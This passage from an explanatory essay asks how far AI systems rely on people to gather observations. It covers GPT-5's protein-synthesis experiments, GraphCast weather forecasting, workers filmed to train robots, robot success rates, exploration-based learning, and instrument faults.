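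Nobody had to look at the wells and report back, but staff still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the instructions that the robots followed. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. GPT-5 noted from the brightness readings that supposedly identical wells were giving very different results, but staff had to find the cause and fix it. They changed several of the stock solutions, in some cases to stop solids from forming, and tested them by hand.

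It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The laboratory also started using better DNA and a better bacterial extract in that round, which staff had developed. Smith and colleagues took the previous record's figures from the earlier paper instead of repeating the method themselves. They also did not compare GPT-5 with human chemists or a standard optimisation program.

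The $422 figure comes from small tubes, which staff tested by hand. The same mixture yielded less than a tenth as much protein in the 384-well plates that the machines used for most of the search. OpenAI also says in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover only one protein and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

### Forecasting the weather from instruments

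Weather forecasters began replacing human observers long before they used AI. People once read most of the thermometers and barometers and judged the clouds by eye. Satellites, automatic stations, buoys and sensors on airliners now supply most of the measurements. GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of reconstructed weather data. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this to forecast up to ten days. It was not trained on written descriptions of weather, and it does not need people to report current conditions.

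People still build the instruments and keep them working. At many stations, staff fill and release the balloons that measure the upper air. In early 2025, the US National Weather Service cut back launches at several sites because of staff shortages. Measurements from aircraft fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A forecasting system can use other data, such as satellite readings, to make up for some missing measurements, but it still depends on many people who never report weather to it.

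### Recording people at work

Instruments can measure an oven's temperature, but kneading and sewing take skill, and most robot developers get this skill from people. In the older method, a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records its camera images and movements. A network then learns to produce the right movements from the images. *AoE* (2026), a paper on a cheaper way to collect video, puts the equipment for this method at more than $50,000 per person, compared with $300 to $800 for handheld grippers with cameras.

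Some companies pay people to do this full time. In 2024, Tesla offered up to $48 an hour for people to collect data in motion-capture suits, a job that involved walking for more than seven hours a day (Fortune, 2024). Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre where 40 trainers operate robots in mock homes, offices and factories. Together they produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 each.

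Filming people doing the work themselves is cheaper. Yang reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1, a Californian company, receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, who wear cameras on their heads while they cook, clean or garden. People who make such videos typically earn $5 to $20 an hour, depending on the region. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that another start-up selling video from gig workers says three leading AI laboratories are among its customers.

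Factory workers may get much less for being filmed. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (Yi [易], 2026) describes a Chinese seamstress who gets an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour for wearing a camera while she sews. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers in India wear cameras too. One of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, packs textiles for $90 a month. She was wearing a camera for the third time when a reporter told her the video was for training robots, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

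The number of people involved can overstate the amount of work. According to Yi, the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from up to 600,000 people. That is about 17 hours each if they all take part. About 2,500 people working full time could record the same amount in that time.

### How well the robots perform

Yang reports that adding more than 20,000 hours of these videos to the training data improved the success rate of Nvidia's robots by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts and unscrewing bottle caps. For a later model, GR00T 2, Nvidia used over 400,000 hours, and the robots' progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, according to Yi.

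This is still far from what a factory requires. Alexander Verl of the International Federation of Robotics told Yang that robots fold a T-shirt successfully about 70 to 80% of the time, while humanoid robots in controlled settings such as factories complete their tasks 99.9% of the time. At a 75% success rate, a robot has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of folding ten shirts in a row without a failure, compared with 99% at a 99.9% success rate. A robot that fails on about one shirt in four needs a person nearby to refold the ones it gets wrong.

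China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). But an analyst told Yang that most of the humanoids mass-produced in China so far have gone to training and research. Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) describes a robot school in Hangzhou where four of the first 30 robots had been placed in jobs after more than two months. One guides museum visitors, one gives tours of the school, one inspects a Nestlé workshop, and one plays the piano, which is the only one of the four jobs that obviously needs skilled hands.

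Progress is slow partly because video doesn't record force or touch, as Yi points out. A film of a baker shows her hands pressing the dough but not how hard the dough pushes back. Robot hands also differ from human ones, so a robot cannot simply copy the movements it sees. Pressure sensors in a glove might capture some of the missing information, and a robot could learn the rest by handling dough itself.

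### Learning by exploring

A system that learns from its own actions doesn't need people to demonstrate anything. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, tested a very simple case in which a simulated agent moved at random around an empty square room and saw only a small area near it. A neural network learned to predict how its own internal summary of the view would change after each action. The network received no words, rewards or examples from people.

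After 100,000 steps, Fang tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal state which of four directions the agent was facing. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 55% for the same network before training, so exploration added only about ten percentage points. Fang also used representational similarity analysis, which researchers have applied to word ratings, to check whether places that were close together had similar internal representations. The correlation rose from 0.03 before training to 0.14 after.

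The method failed in a layout with four rooms. The agent moved at random, so it rarely got through the narrow doorways and spent less than 3% of its time outside the room where it started. An agent that looked for unfamiliar places might have done better.

Fang argues that no amount of text can supply this kind of spatial structure. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because it included no text-trained model. Other researchers have found something like coordinates for real places inside text-trained models.

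Language models can also set up this kind of learning for a robot. Berman and colleagues gave several models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for simulated legged robots by trial and error, using rewards the models chose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently produced the best controllers, without recordings of people or animals walking. But no model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

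A robot can learn by trial and error in a simulation without breaking anything when it falls. But a robot that learns to knead from scratch has to use real dough, unless someone can simulate dough accurately.

### Which needs would last

The seamstress's employer needs her skill only until robots can sew as well as she does. After that, her skill is recorded in a form the company can copy to any number of machines.

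Nobody knows how long the recording will take. A Micro1 executive told Yang that robots probably need "billions of hours" of video, though the company sells such video and has a reason to expect a large market. At Micro1's current rate, one billion hours would take more than 500 years. Puneet Jindal, who runs another data company, thinks demand from robot developers will stay strong for three years, after which simulation or converted YouTube videos might replace these recordings.

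When conditions change, AI systems need new observations, but people don't always have to make them. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company collects video in several countries, points out that kitchens and brooms in India differ from those in the United States. A robot trained in one country may therefore need more examples from the other. If it already sweeps well, it might collect them itself. A robot with a camera can also see for itself that a kitchen's bin has moved since yesterday.

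Instruments also break. A faulty probe stuck at 180°C gives the same reading as an accurate one in an oven at 180°C. Comparing two probes can reveal that one is wrong, and comparing three can usually show which, so a system can detect many faults without a human inspector. A robot might be able to replace the faulty probe, but a person is usually cheaper. Anthropic's index of American job tasks suggests that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical ones, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3%. Maintenance may therefore remain human work for some time, although one technician can look after hundreds of probes doing work that would otherwise require many observers.

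Information about what people want is harder to collect with instruments, because people may change what they say when they know they are being recorded. An oven is just as hot with a thermometer inside, and a seamstress probably sews in much the same way with a camera on her head. But a baker who would tell a colleague that she is thinking of leaving might not say so if she knew there was a microphone in the kitchen. A more sensitive microphone would not help if she does not trust whoever is listening. She might trust an AI system enough to tell it directly. The system would still depend on her for the information, but it would not need another person to pass it on.
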